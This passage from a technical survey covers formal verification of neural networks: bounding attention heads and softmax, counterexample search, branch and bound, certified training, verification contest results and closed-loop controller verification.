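These are large improvements, but the proved share is still low on the harder tasks. One reason is that the method treats scores and values as unrelated. Ataei gives an example in which moving a token raises its score but lowers its value. Bounding the two separately combines the highest value with the highest weight, which no input produces. The resulting excess in the output bound shrinks only in proportion to the size of the input set, so it remains a sizeable share of the output's true range even for tiny perturbations.

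### Every attention head of GPT-2 small

Ataei's own method keeps scores and values linked by adding a variable for each product of two uncertain quantities, such as an attention weight and a change in a token. It arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. All real products satisfy this condition, and standard optimization software can handle it. The excess then shrinks with the square of the perturbation.

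Ataei applied the method to each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately, allowing every normalized token to move by a given fraction of its length. The table shows medians. Excess is the gap between the proven bound and the largest output found by search, as a share of the output's range. The second column shows the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound for each head's least certain attention weight.

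| Token change | Upper bound ÷ lower bound | Excess, linked | Excess, separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.4 | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| 1% | 14 | 13.5% | 32.2% |
| 2% | 190 | 21.2% | 34.9% |

The last two rows also include longer contexts. The linked bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and alpha-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But a single bound took a median of 22 seconds to compute with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen. Each bound limits only how far one head's output can move in one direction, so it doesn't prove anything about which word the model will predict.

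### Polynomial bounds for softmax

Xie and Alanwar built a softmax enclosure from polynomials. For three scores, let d1 = s2 − s1 and d2 = s3 − s1. The first weight is then

sigmoid(−d1 − log(1 + e^(d2 − d1))).

The subtractions are exact on polynomial zonotopes. The logarithmic term and the sigmoid each depend on one variable, so a Taylor or Chebyshev polynomial with a proven error bound can replace each. Enclosing the exponentials and the reciprocal separately fails on wide score sets, because the computed range of the denominator can include zero.

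The test used scores centred at 1.5, 0 and −1, each allowed to change by up to the same amount. The table shows the largest change for which each method could prove that the first weight stays above the others.

| Method | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.576 | 0.614 |
| Degree 4 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| Degree 8 | 0.612 | 0.613 |

The exact limit is 0.750, where the first two scores can meet. Interval arithmetic reached 0.456, and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 2 gave the best result, 0.654. Higher degrees didn't help because the program keeps only terms up to total degree 3 and moves the rest into the error.

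Simpler methods do better on this test. The exact interval formula for each weight, given earlier, proves a change of about 0.69. Comparing the scores directly proves the full 0.750, because softmax preserves their order. Polynomials are more promising when the scores are correlated and later layers need the weights themselves. For one zonotope of scores, Xie and Alanwar's linear enclosure had 6.3 times the true area, and their degree-8 Chebyshev enclosure had 1.3 times. However, they measured the errors in that demonstration instead of proving bounds on them.

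### What the proofs cover

Most proofs for whole transformers show that a classifier's label stays the same when the numbers representing its input change slightly. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that such changes can represent word substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps. The sentiment classifiers in the 2026 tests had at most six layers, and the GPT-2 results cover single attention heads.

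Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that some guarantees for large language models apply to a filter around the model, some are statistical statements about a distribution of prompts, and some come from monitors that enforce rules while the model runs. None of these guarantees bounds the model's own calculations for every allowed input.

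## What to do when the bound is still too loose

When a verifier returns "unknown", either the requirement is false or the bounds are too wide to prove it. No bound can prove a false requirement, so the first step is to look for a counterexample.

### Telling a false requirement from a loose bound

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the requirement. If a step leaves the input set, PGD moves back to the nearest allowed input.

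In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), PGD soon finds inputs with y = 2, such as (1, 0), so the requirement y ≤ 1.5 is false. The requirement y ≤ 2.5 remains open because backward linear bounds only give y ≤ 3. PGD needs several starting points because both ReLUs output 0 on a quarter of the input square. The gradient there is 0, so a search that starts in that region never moves.

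If PGD finds no counterexample after many restarts, the bound is probably the problem, judging by results from the 2026 contest. Ladner and colleagues describe an entry called SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, but proved only 544 claims, compared with 1,982. Finding counterexamples is evidently easier than proving claims. PGD can still miss some, however, and the contest's SoundnessBench problems include counterexamples that the designers deliberately made hard for PGD to find.

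The next step is to find where the looseness enters by running many allowed inputs through the network, recording each neuron's smallest and largest values, and comparing these ranges with the computed bounds layer by layer. A value outside its bounds points to a bug or a rounding problem in the verifier. The first layer where the bounds become much wider than the sampled ranges is the place to look for lost precision.

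This comparison can mislead because random samples rarely come near the extremes when there are many inputs. The sum of 784 inputs that each lie in [−1, 1] can reach ±784, but 1,000 random samples usually stay within about ±60. Running PGD on individual neurons gives a fairer comparison. The ranges of separate neurons can also look perfect when their joint range is badly wrong, as in the running example, so the sums and differences that the next layer uses are worth checking too.

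Finally, it helps to count the unstable neurons. If a ReLU network has none, it is linear on the input set. Apart from rounding error, linear bounds are then exact, and if they fail to prove a requirement, the network violates it. With ten unstable neurons, there are at most 1,024 combinations of signs, which a program can check one by one. With several hundred, the program has to rule out most combinations in large groups.

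The number of unstable neurons matters even if the function stays the same. Relusplitter, another set in the contest, contains networks rewritten to make stable neurons unstable. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input z always lies in [1, 3] is stable and outputs z. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same output but introduces two unstable neurons that a verifier must approximate.

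### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound turns one hard problem into many easier ones:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set.
2. If the bound doesn't prove the requirement, divide the set into cases.
3. Bound each case separately and discard the ones that are now proved.
4. Search the remaining cases for counterexamples and split them again.

The requirement holds once no cases remain.

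The simplest way to split the problem into cases is to halve the range of one input. Narrower ranges make some neurons stable and reduce the error at the others. In the running example, halving both input ranges gives four boxes, and the largest of their upper bounds is 2.5. With 16 boxes the bound is 2.25, and with 64 it is 2.125. For boxes of width w the bound is 2 + w/2, which never reaches 2 because the boxes at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) always contain points where one neuron changes sign.

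Input splitting works best with few inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for the five-input ACAS Xu aircraft networks, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Splitting neurons

Splitting a ReLU neuron creates two cases, one where its input z is nonnegative and one where z is nonpositive. The neuron outputs z in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither case needs an approximation for that neuron.

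Suppose the verifier splits the first hidden neuron of the running example, whose input is z1 = x1 + x2. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, so y is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 but h2 still needs its upper line, which gives

y ≤ z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The split leaves the overall bound at 3, but only the case z1 ≥ 0 now needs more work. Splitting that case on the sign of z2 = x1 − x2 makes y equal to 2·x1 or x1 + x2, both of which are at most 2. Three cases are therefore enough to prove the exact bound.

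Splitting a neuron may not improve the worst case, so a verifier has to choose neurons carefully and may have to split several levels deep before the overall bound improves.

### How beta-CROWN uses the split

A split can even loosen a bound if the program ignores the condition that defines the case. For example, when z1 ≥ 0, the program replaces h1 with z1 and uses 0 as the lower function for h2, which gives the lower bound y ≥ z1 = x1 + x2. Over the whole input square, x1 + x2 can be as low as −2, whereas the lower bound before the split was 0. The minimum occurs at (−1, −1), where z1 is negative, so that point doesn't belong to this case.

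Beta-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the condition into the bound. Because z1 is nonnegative in this case, subtracting β·z1 for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression. The result is still a valid lower bound:

y ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2).

With β = 1 this gives y ≥ 0. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the program adds β·z1 instead. For a neuron deep in the network, the program makes this adjustment when the backward pass reaches that neuron, then continues substituting back to the inputs.

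Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the program can adjust β by gradient descent, along with the slopes α that alpha-CROWN already optimizes, and needs no linear programming solver. Alpha-beta-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters.

Some tools also reuse results from finished cases. If a verifier proves that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive, it can skip every other case with this combination. NeuralSAT uses a technique for this from programs that solve logic problems, and alpha-beta-CROWN turns such results into linear constraints that tighten the bounds in other cases.

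### Cutting along the kinks

Input splitting and neuron splitting can be combined. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) cuts the input set along the surface where a neuron changes sign, or along a linear estimate of that surface.

One example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs, p and q, as ReLU(p) + ReLU(q − p). Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so the output is at most 1, but symbolic intervals give an upper bound of 1.5. Repeatedly halving the ranges of p and q never brings the bound down to 1, for the same reason as in the running example. A single diagonal cut along p = q gives the exact bound of 1, because the output is then exactly q on one side and p on the other.

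The DCut tool computes the bound in two passes because the bounding method expects a box. It first changes to coordinates in which the cut is parallel to an axis and uses a linear programming solver to find the new ranges. Half of the square is a triangle, so the new box contains points outside the triangle, and the bound is still 1.5. But this pass shows that q − p is nonnegative on one side of the cut. DCut stores that fact and repeats the calculation in the original coordinates, which gives a bound of 1.

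For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut has only a lower and an upper formula for the neuron's input. It creates up to three cases: one where the lower formula is nonnegative, one where the upper formula is nonpositive, and one where neither holds and the neuron may remain unstable.

ReluVal halves one input range at a time. DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu problems. On one problem, DCut needed 64 cases and ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the problems, because every cut requires the linear programming solver. ReluVal dates from 2018, so the experiment shows that the cuts are effective but not that they would help the best current verifiers.

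### Splitting with affine forms

Affine forms suit this kind of splitting because the neurons share noise symbols, so a condition on one neuron also restricts the others. An affine arithmetic decision diagram stores the cases as a tree. Each branching point contains the affine form of a ReLU's input and has one branch for each sign. Each leaf contains the resulting output form and the conditions on the path to it.

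For the running example, the tree tests the signs of e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Its four leaves contain 2·e1, e1 + e2, e1 − e2 and 0. Bounding each leaf under its sign conditions gives the exact range, [0, 2]. If the conditions on a path contradict each other, the program can delete that branch. Otherwise each unstable neuron can double the number of leaves.

*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations* (Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier et al., 2025) compared these diagrams with plain zonotopes. Its Iris network has eight hidden neurons and classified 69 of 75 flowers correctly. Decision diagrams proved that 63 flowers would still be classified correctly under manufacturing variation in the circuit, and zonotopes proved this for 59. The diagrams took 0.18 seconds and the zonotopes 0.27, although the two programs are written in different languages. On an MNIST network with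 ten hidden neurons, the two methods gave very similar results. Results on networks this small are weak evidence of how the method would cope with hundreds of unstable neurons.

CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time, and uses the output's affine form to discard inputs that can't be unsafe. In the running example, this form is y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, where e1 is the input x1. Violating the requirement y ≤ 2.5 would take e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 > 1.5. The e3 and e4 error terms contribute at most 1 in total, so x1 would have to exceed 0.5. CORA can therefore discard every input with x1 ≤ 0.5 and compute new bounds for the rest. The upper bound on this smaller set falls to 2.4, which meets the requirement and completes the proof.

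Kranzlmüller and colleagues use the same calculation to locate the inputs at which a network's output is zero. Alpha-beta-CROWN gained a similar feature for its own bounds in 2025. Its developers report that the feature more than halved the problem size and running time when they verified functions that prove the stability of controllers.

### The limit that better slopes cannot pass

Splitting removes approximations one case at a time. Another option is to improve the approximation itself, but adjusting slopes can only go so far.

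For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, the tightest convex set around the graph is a triangle. Its sides lie on h = 0, h = z and the line joining the graph's endpoints. CROWN, DeepZ and alpha-CROWN all use this triangle or something looser. A linear programming solver can apply all the triangles in a network at once, which gives the best bound available from convex approximations of individual ReLUs.

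In the running example, that best bound is 3, which backward linear bounds also give. At the input (1, 0), for instance, each triangle allows an output of 1.5 when the true output is 1.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the triangle problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Compared with much faster methods, the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the largest perturbation a verifier could prove safe and the smallest one PGD found that broke the network. They concluded that the whole class of methods probably faces an inherent barrier.

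The triangles miss the relation between z1 and z2. In the running example, |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2, since it equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Any ReLU satisfies ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Adding the two neurons therefore gives

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Because z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the right side of the joint constraint is x1 + 1, which is at most 2. The constraint gives the exact bound without splitting. The two separate upper lines sum to (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which is higher by 1 everywhere.

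Finding joint constraints is harder than using them. A layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, and for each pair a program would have to bound the joint range of the two inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses multipliers to add selected constraints to its backward pass, as it does for split conditions. It gets some of these constraints from cases it has already proved.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without joint constraints. It still treats each neuron separately, but bounds its output as a function of all its inputs, not just their weighted sum z. In the running example, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives exactly 2. The barrier therefore applies only to methods that approximate each ReLU as a function of z alone. A neuron with n inputs can have around 2ⁿ bounds of the new kind, so a program has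 to pick out the useful ones. In the paper's experiments, even a fast version proved more than the best possible triangle-based method.

### Tighter bounds or more cases

A tighter bound may reduce the number of cases, but each case takes longer to compute. In the eight-layer comparison by Fingerhut and colleagues, alpha-CROWN took about 80 times as long as CROWN, so it would have to reduce the number of cases by more than a factor of about 80 to save time. Since each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, that means saving more than six full levels. DCut usually needed far fewer cases but still took more time.

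The annual contest is the best available test of this trade-off, because every tool has the same time limit for each problem. The scores below are for its main track, which had 16 sets of problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026. A tool earns up to 100 points for each set. The 2025 scores come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Approach | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Claims proved, 2026 |
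|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | Backward linear bounds, splitting, joint constraints | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, splitting, exact solvers | not entered | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds combined with logical reasoning about cases | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 |
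| SuperSimple | CROWN and alpha-CROWN, no splitting | not entered | 665.3 | 544 |

According to both contest reports, the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. These bounds are looser than some alternatives, but one processor can compute them for thousands of cases at once. The gap between SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting and joint constraints add, although SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 sets.

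Vibecheck, which came second, is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It uses many of the methods described here, including zonotopes and optimized slopes, so you can't tell from its score which of them matters most.

CORA came fourth of seven in 2025 and sixth of thirteen in 2026. Its share of the available points fell from 62% to 44%, mostly because it entered a smaller proportion of the problem sets. Its average on the sets it entered rose from about 71 points to 81. Teams can choose sets that suit their tools, so this average isn't directly comparable with alpha-beta-CROWN's average of 98 across all 24 sets.

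CORA came seventh of eight in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes that version as relying mainly on polynomial zonotopes. The later versions process ordinary zonotopes in large batches and use more elaborate splitting. CORA's rise fits the general pattern that, on large networks, many quick bounds tend to work better than a few precise ones. It doesn't prove that the simpler sets were better, because the competitors and problems changed too.

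PyRAT, which also uses zonotopes, came third in both years and gave no incorrect answers in 2026, so zonotopes themselves are not what limits CORA's performance.

### Retraining the network

If neither tighter bounds nor more cases are enough, the remaining option is to change the network. Certified training makes the computed bounds part of what the network learns to improve. With interval bounds, each training step works as follows:

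1. Choose a training image and put a box around it that contains all the allowed changes.
2. Use interval bound propagation to bound the score of every class.
3. Combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others.
4. Compute the usual training loss from these worst-case scores, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label.

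Training with intervals has often given higher certified accuracy than training with tighter linear bounds, even though tighter bounds describe the worst case more accurately. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) argues that tighter bounds can respond to changes in the weights in ways that make training harder, for example by jumping suddenly.

CROWN's rule for choosing lower slopes can cause such a jump. In the running example, it sets the slope to 1 for both neurons, which gives y ≥ −2. If training subtracts 0.01 from each neuron's input, the input ranges shift from [−2, 2] to [−2.01, 1.99], the rule sets both slopes to 0, and the lower bound jumps to 0. Jumps like this can mislead gradient descent, which relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects. Under the same shift, the interval lower bound stays at 0 and the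 interval upper bound falls only from 4 to 3.98.

How loose intervals are on an ordinary network is also a poor guide to how loose they will be on a network trained with them. The tightness measurements by Mao and colleagues showed that such training can make interval arithmetic nearly exact, but it lowers standard accuracy.

Tighter bounds can still work well in training, particularly for problems with few inputs. Harapanahalli and colleagues used CROWN in the training loss for a drone controller with ten state variables, and in under ten minutes obtained a controller with a proven region of stable behaviour. Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained with zonotopes and designed their loss so that a value of zero proves safety, which removes the need for a separate verification step.

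### Where certified accuracy stands

Recent methods for image classifiers combine the two aims. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes a weighted average of the interval loss and the ordinary loss on images perturbed by PGD. A smaller weight on the interval loss preserves more accuracy but leaves more work for the verifier.

The 2026 contest used six networks trained this way. Before the contest, their designer ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The perturbation is the largest allowed change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

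| Dataset and perturbation | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

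These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Mirman and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best CIFAR-10 classifiers without certification were above 95% accuracy. The ordinary accuracy of certified networks also falls by about 27 percentage points when the perturbation increases from 2/255 to 8/255.

The first two rows show that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. If all those images were safe, its certified accuracy would be about 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network could therefore be more robust, and a faster verifier might reverse their order without retraining.

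### What interval training can never achieve

Mirman and colleagues proved the three-point limit for interval analysis with a short argument. In it, the network must give a negative output at the points −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Full robustness means the output keeps the correct sign everywhere less than 1 away from each point. The output must then change sign exactly at −1 and 1, so it is 0 at both.

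Their main theorem says that if a network gives the same output at two inputs, the bounds that interval analysis computes for some interval strictly between them also include that output. Here, the computed bounds must include 0 for some interval inside (−1, 1). The true output is positive throughout that interval, but interval analysis can't prove it, whatever the network's weights or number of layers.

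The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, illustrates the loss. For x in [−a, a], the true output lies in [1 − a, 1], so it is positive for every a below 1. Interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs equal a at the same time and gives [1 − 2a, 1], which proves that the output is positive only for a below 0.5.

The theorem rules out only interval proofs that reach all the way to the midpoint between two classes. Earlier work cited by Mirman and colleagues showed that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, so a large enough network can be proved robust at distances as close to the midpoint as desired. Mirman and colleagues' result for networks with one hidden layer is stricter, because it applies even when the required distance is well short of the midpoint. Neither impossibility result gives a ceiling for certified accuracy on real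 images, so they can explain only part of the gap in the table.

The limits also apply only to proofs by interval analysis. Backward linear bounds give the exact lower bound of 1 − a for 1 − |x|, and so does splitting the input at 0. A network can therefore be trained with interval bounds and then verified with a tighter method, as the six networks in the table were.

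## Neural controllers over many time steps

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position and speed, and outputs a command that changes that state. The new state is the controller's next input, so an overestimate at one step widens the input set of the next. To verify such a closed loop, a program encloses every state the system can reach over, say, 50 steps. It then checks that the enclosure avoids all unsafe states or ends inside a target.

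The system x(next) = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x halves its single state variable x at every step, so the range of x shrinks to about a thousandth of its initial width after ten steps. If x starts in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and both bounds are exact. Adding them as unrelated intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5], so the computed width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about 58 times the initial width after ten steps. The final enclosure is about 59,000 times as wide as the true range, although the bound on the controller was exact for its input interval at every step.

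The verifier therefore has to express the network's command in the same variables as the state, because a tight range for the output is not enough. For example, if x = e and u = −0.5·e, then x + u is exactly 0.5·e.

### One step of a verified simulation

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, use Taylor models for this. Each control step works as follows:

1. Write the current state as a Taylor model whose variables are the system's initial state.
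2. Carry the model through the network layer by layer, which gives each command as a Taylor model in the same variables.
3. Hold the command constant until the next control step, and enclose the solution of the system's differential equation over that period.
4. Check the enclosure against the unsafe states, evaluate it at the end of the period, and use the result as the next state.

In the second step, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each activation. It substitutes the neuron's input into each and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder. This is not always the polynomial that approximates the activation with the smaller error.

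The third step needs a remainder proven to cover the integration error. The state at time t equals the initial state plus the integral of its rate of change, so inserting a guessed path into that integral produces a better guess. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The program repeats the insertion a few times to get a polynomial p, guesses a remainder I, and inserts p + I. If the result lies inside p + I, so does the true solution. Otherwise, the program enlarges I and tries again.

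For example, let dx/dt = −x, with x0 in [−1, 1], over 0.1 seconds. One insertion gives the polynomial x0 − x0·t. Inserting this polynomial with a guessed remainder of ±0.01 gives a result that differs from the polynomial by at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, so the guess is valid. Another round tightens the remainder to ±0.0056, while the largest true error is 0.0048. A guess of ±0.005 would fail because the insertion gives ±0.0055, which is wider than the guess.

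The enclosure covers every moment of the period, so a proof also rules out collisions between two control steps.

### Slowing the growth of the remainder

The remainder of a Taylor model is still an interval, so it widens at every layer of the network and, in a closed loop, at every time step.

POLAR reduces this growth with symbolic remainders. Suppose two layers have linear parts A1 and A2, and the incoming remainder has radius r. Ordinary arithmetic gives the outgoing remainder a radius of |A2||A1|r. POLAR stores the original box and the product of the matrices, so terms with opposite signs can cancel and the radius becomes |A2·A1|r. This method covers only the linear part of each layer, and POLAR converts the stored errors to an interval at the network's output. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

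Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller. The table shows the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 control steps with order-4 Taylor models. The initial radius is half the width of the range of starting states.

| Initial radius | Plain Taylor models | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein polynomials too |
|---|---|---|---|
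| 0.05 | 0.00049 (332 s) | 0.000062 (270 s) | 0.000062 (270 s) |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 (431 s) | 0.00019 (304 s) | 0.00019 (304 s) |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 (761 s) | 0.00092 (403 s) | 0.00081 (396 s) |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | 0.037 (1,271 s) |

Symbolic remainders narrowed the result by a factor of five to eight and saved time, because smaller sets are easier to integrate. Bernstein polynomials made little difference except on the largest starting set, where the run failed without them. Even there, POLAR used them for only 3.25% of the activations.

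Verisig 2.0, an earlier Taylor-model tool for smooth activations, uses preconditioning, which writes the set of states as an outer function applied to an inner one. The inner function contains the dependence on the initial state and the accumulated remainder, scaled to keep its values within [−1, 1]. The outer function maps that box to the current state. The tool computes the next step for plain variables in [−1, 1], without the old remainder. It then chooses new outer coordinates and moves everything else, including the new errors, into the inner function.

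This was not enough for the quadrotor. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute three control steps, and at the fourth the remainders of the controller's output reached 10¹⁵.

The choice of coordinates matters a great deal. Rudolf Lohner's QR method, developed in the 1980s for differential equations, uses axes that turn with the system. Suppose a controller makes a system spiral in towards its target, so that each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. An upright box grows by a factor of 0.9·√2, or about 1.27, per step. After ten steps it is 11 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has shrunk to about a third of its original width. Lohner's method instead does the following at each step:

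1. Multiply the matrix of current axes by the linear part of the step.
2. Factor the product into Q·R, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is triangular.
3. Take the columns of Q as the new axes, and multiply the error radii by |R|.
4. Convert the step's new errors to these axes and add them.

In the spiral, R is 0.9 times the identity matrix, apart from signs, so old errors shrink by 10% per step. Axes that followed the system exactly could become nearly parallel, and converting a new error to them could then enlarge it greatly. With perpendicular axes, the conversion widens an error by a factor of at most √n for n state variables.

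The doubletons described earlier use the same idea. They were too slow for wide layers, but a quadrotor has only 12 state variables. A program can therefore use rotating axes between time steps and a different method inside the network.

### The tools of 2023

POLAR-Express added multithreading and a faster treatment of ReLU to POLAR. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares it with six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables. The table covers 29 problems and five of the tools. "Settled" means that the tool proved or disproved the property. The car-following problem has six state variables.

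| Tool | Problems it could attempt | Settled | Car following | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 | 29 | 2.8 s | 529 s |
| CORA | 28 | 25 | 3.7 s | unsound |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | undecided | undecided |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 | 1,980 s | undecided |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow* | 29 | 2 | undecided | undecided |

The last row combines alpha-beta-CROWN, which bounds networks tightly, with Flow*, which solves differential equations using Taylor models. The two exchange only intervals, and the combination settled only two problems, both with false properties. A later tool, CROWN-Reach, uses the same two components but inserts CROWN's linear bounds into the Taylor models, so the command stays linked to the state. It also splits the starting set. In the 2026 contest described below, it settled 21 of the 22 problems it entered.

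CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not contain all the simulated trajectories, so they were not enclosures. Wang and colleagues also found that CORA's results on another benchmark differed from the other tools' results. They chose the settings for every tool, and the developers of the competing tools might have chosen better ones.

### CLIPPER and CORA in discrete time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER, a closed-loop verifier that relies on linear bounds and splitting. It joins the controller and the equations of motion for all time steps into one large graph. Every nonlinear term in the equations gets a lower and an upper linear bound, much as a neuron does. Backward substitution can then run from a late state through many steps to the initial state. By default, CLIPPER computes a box at each step, and it uses linear bounds across steps only where the boxes fail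 to prove the property.

CLIPPER can split a neuron, a range of initial states or a range of states at an intermediate step. After an intermediate split, it must recompute the later bounds for each piece. In tests on two systems with 96 pieces each, allowing intermediate splits gave final sets with 27% and 40% less volume than splitting only the initial states, but took 15% to 25% longer.

It never split a neuron in the main comparison. One controller has 500 ReLUs, but only seven were unstable in the initial pass. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

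The comparison used 12 instances from the annual ARCH-COMP contest, converted to discrete time by the forward Euler method. The method replaces the differential equation with x(next) = x + δ·f(x, u), which assumes the rate of change stays constant for δ seconds. The table shows times in seconds for three of the six tools. A dash means the tool failed, and an asterisk marks an instance whose requirement does not hold.

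| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
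| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |

CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA solved eight, and immrax, which combines interval methods with CROWN, solved seven. The other three tools solved four each. On the four instances with false requirements, "solved" only means that the tool finished computing its sets. On the other eight, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five, which reduces CLIPPER's lead from two instances to one.

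CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, gave the tightest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CORA failed on the airplane and attitude control, two of the larger systems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to computational demands that grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network. CLIPPER's boxes are subject to the wrapping effect when the set of states rotates, which probably explains why CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the unicycle and both navigation problems.

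Discretization changes some answers. TORA, the cart on a spring, has almost no damping, so without control its swing stays nearly constant. Each half-second Euler step enlarges the swing by 12%, or about threefold over ten steps, and the controller can push the cart only weakly. The discrete cart therefore misses the target in TORA 2 and 3, although several tools have proved that the continuous one reaches it.

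TORA 1 raises a more serious doubt. Its stated step is one second, and every state variable must stay within ±2. A short calculation shows that, with that step, the cart's position is below −2.3 at the third step whatever the controller does. Either the experiments used a shorter step than stated, or the reported proofs of this instance are wrong.

Akinwande and colleagues also had to modify CROWN-Reach, which has no discrete-time mode. The modified version solved only four instances, but this is weak evidence of how the original performs in continuous time.

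### The same systems in continuous time

ARCH-COMP is a friendly contest that publishes results without ranking the tools. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four of those tools on the same benchmarks and hardware. The outcomes hardly changed, but JuliaReach became much faster, and its time for one double pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

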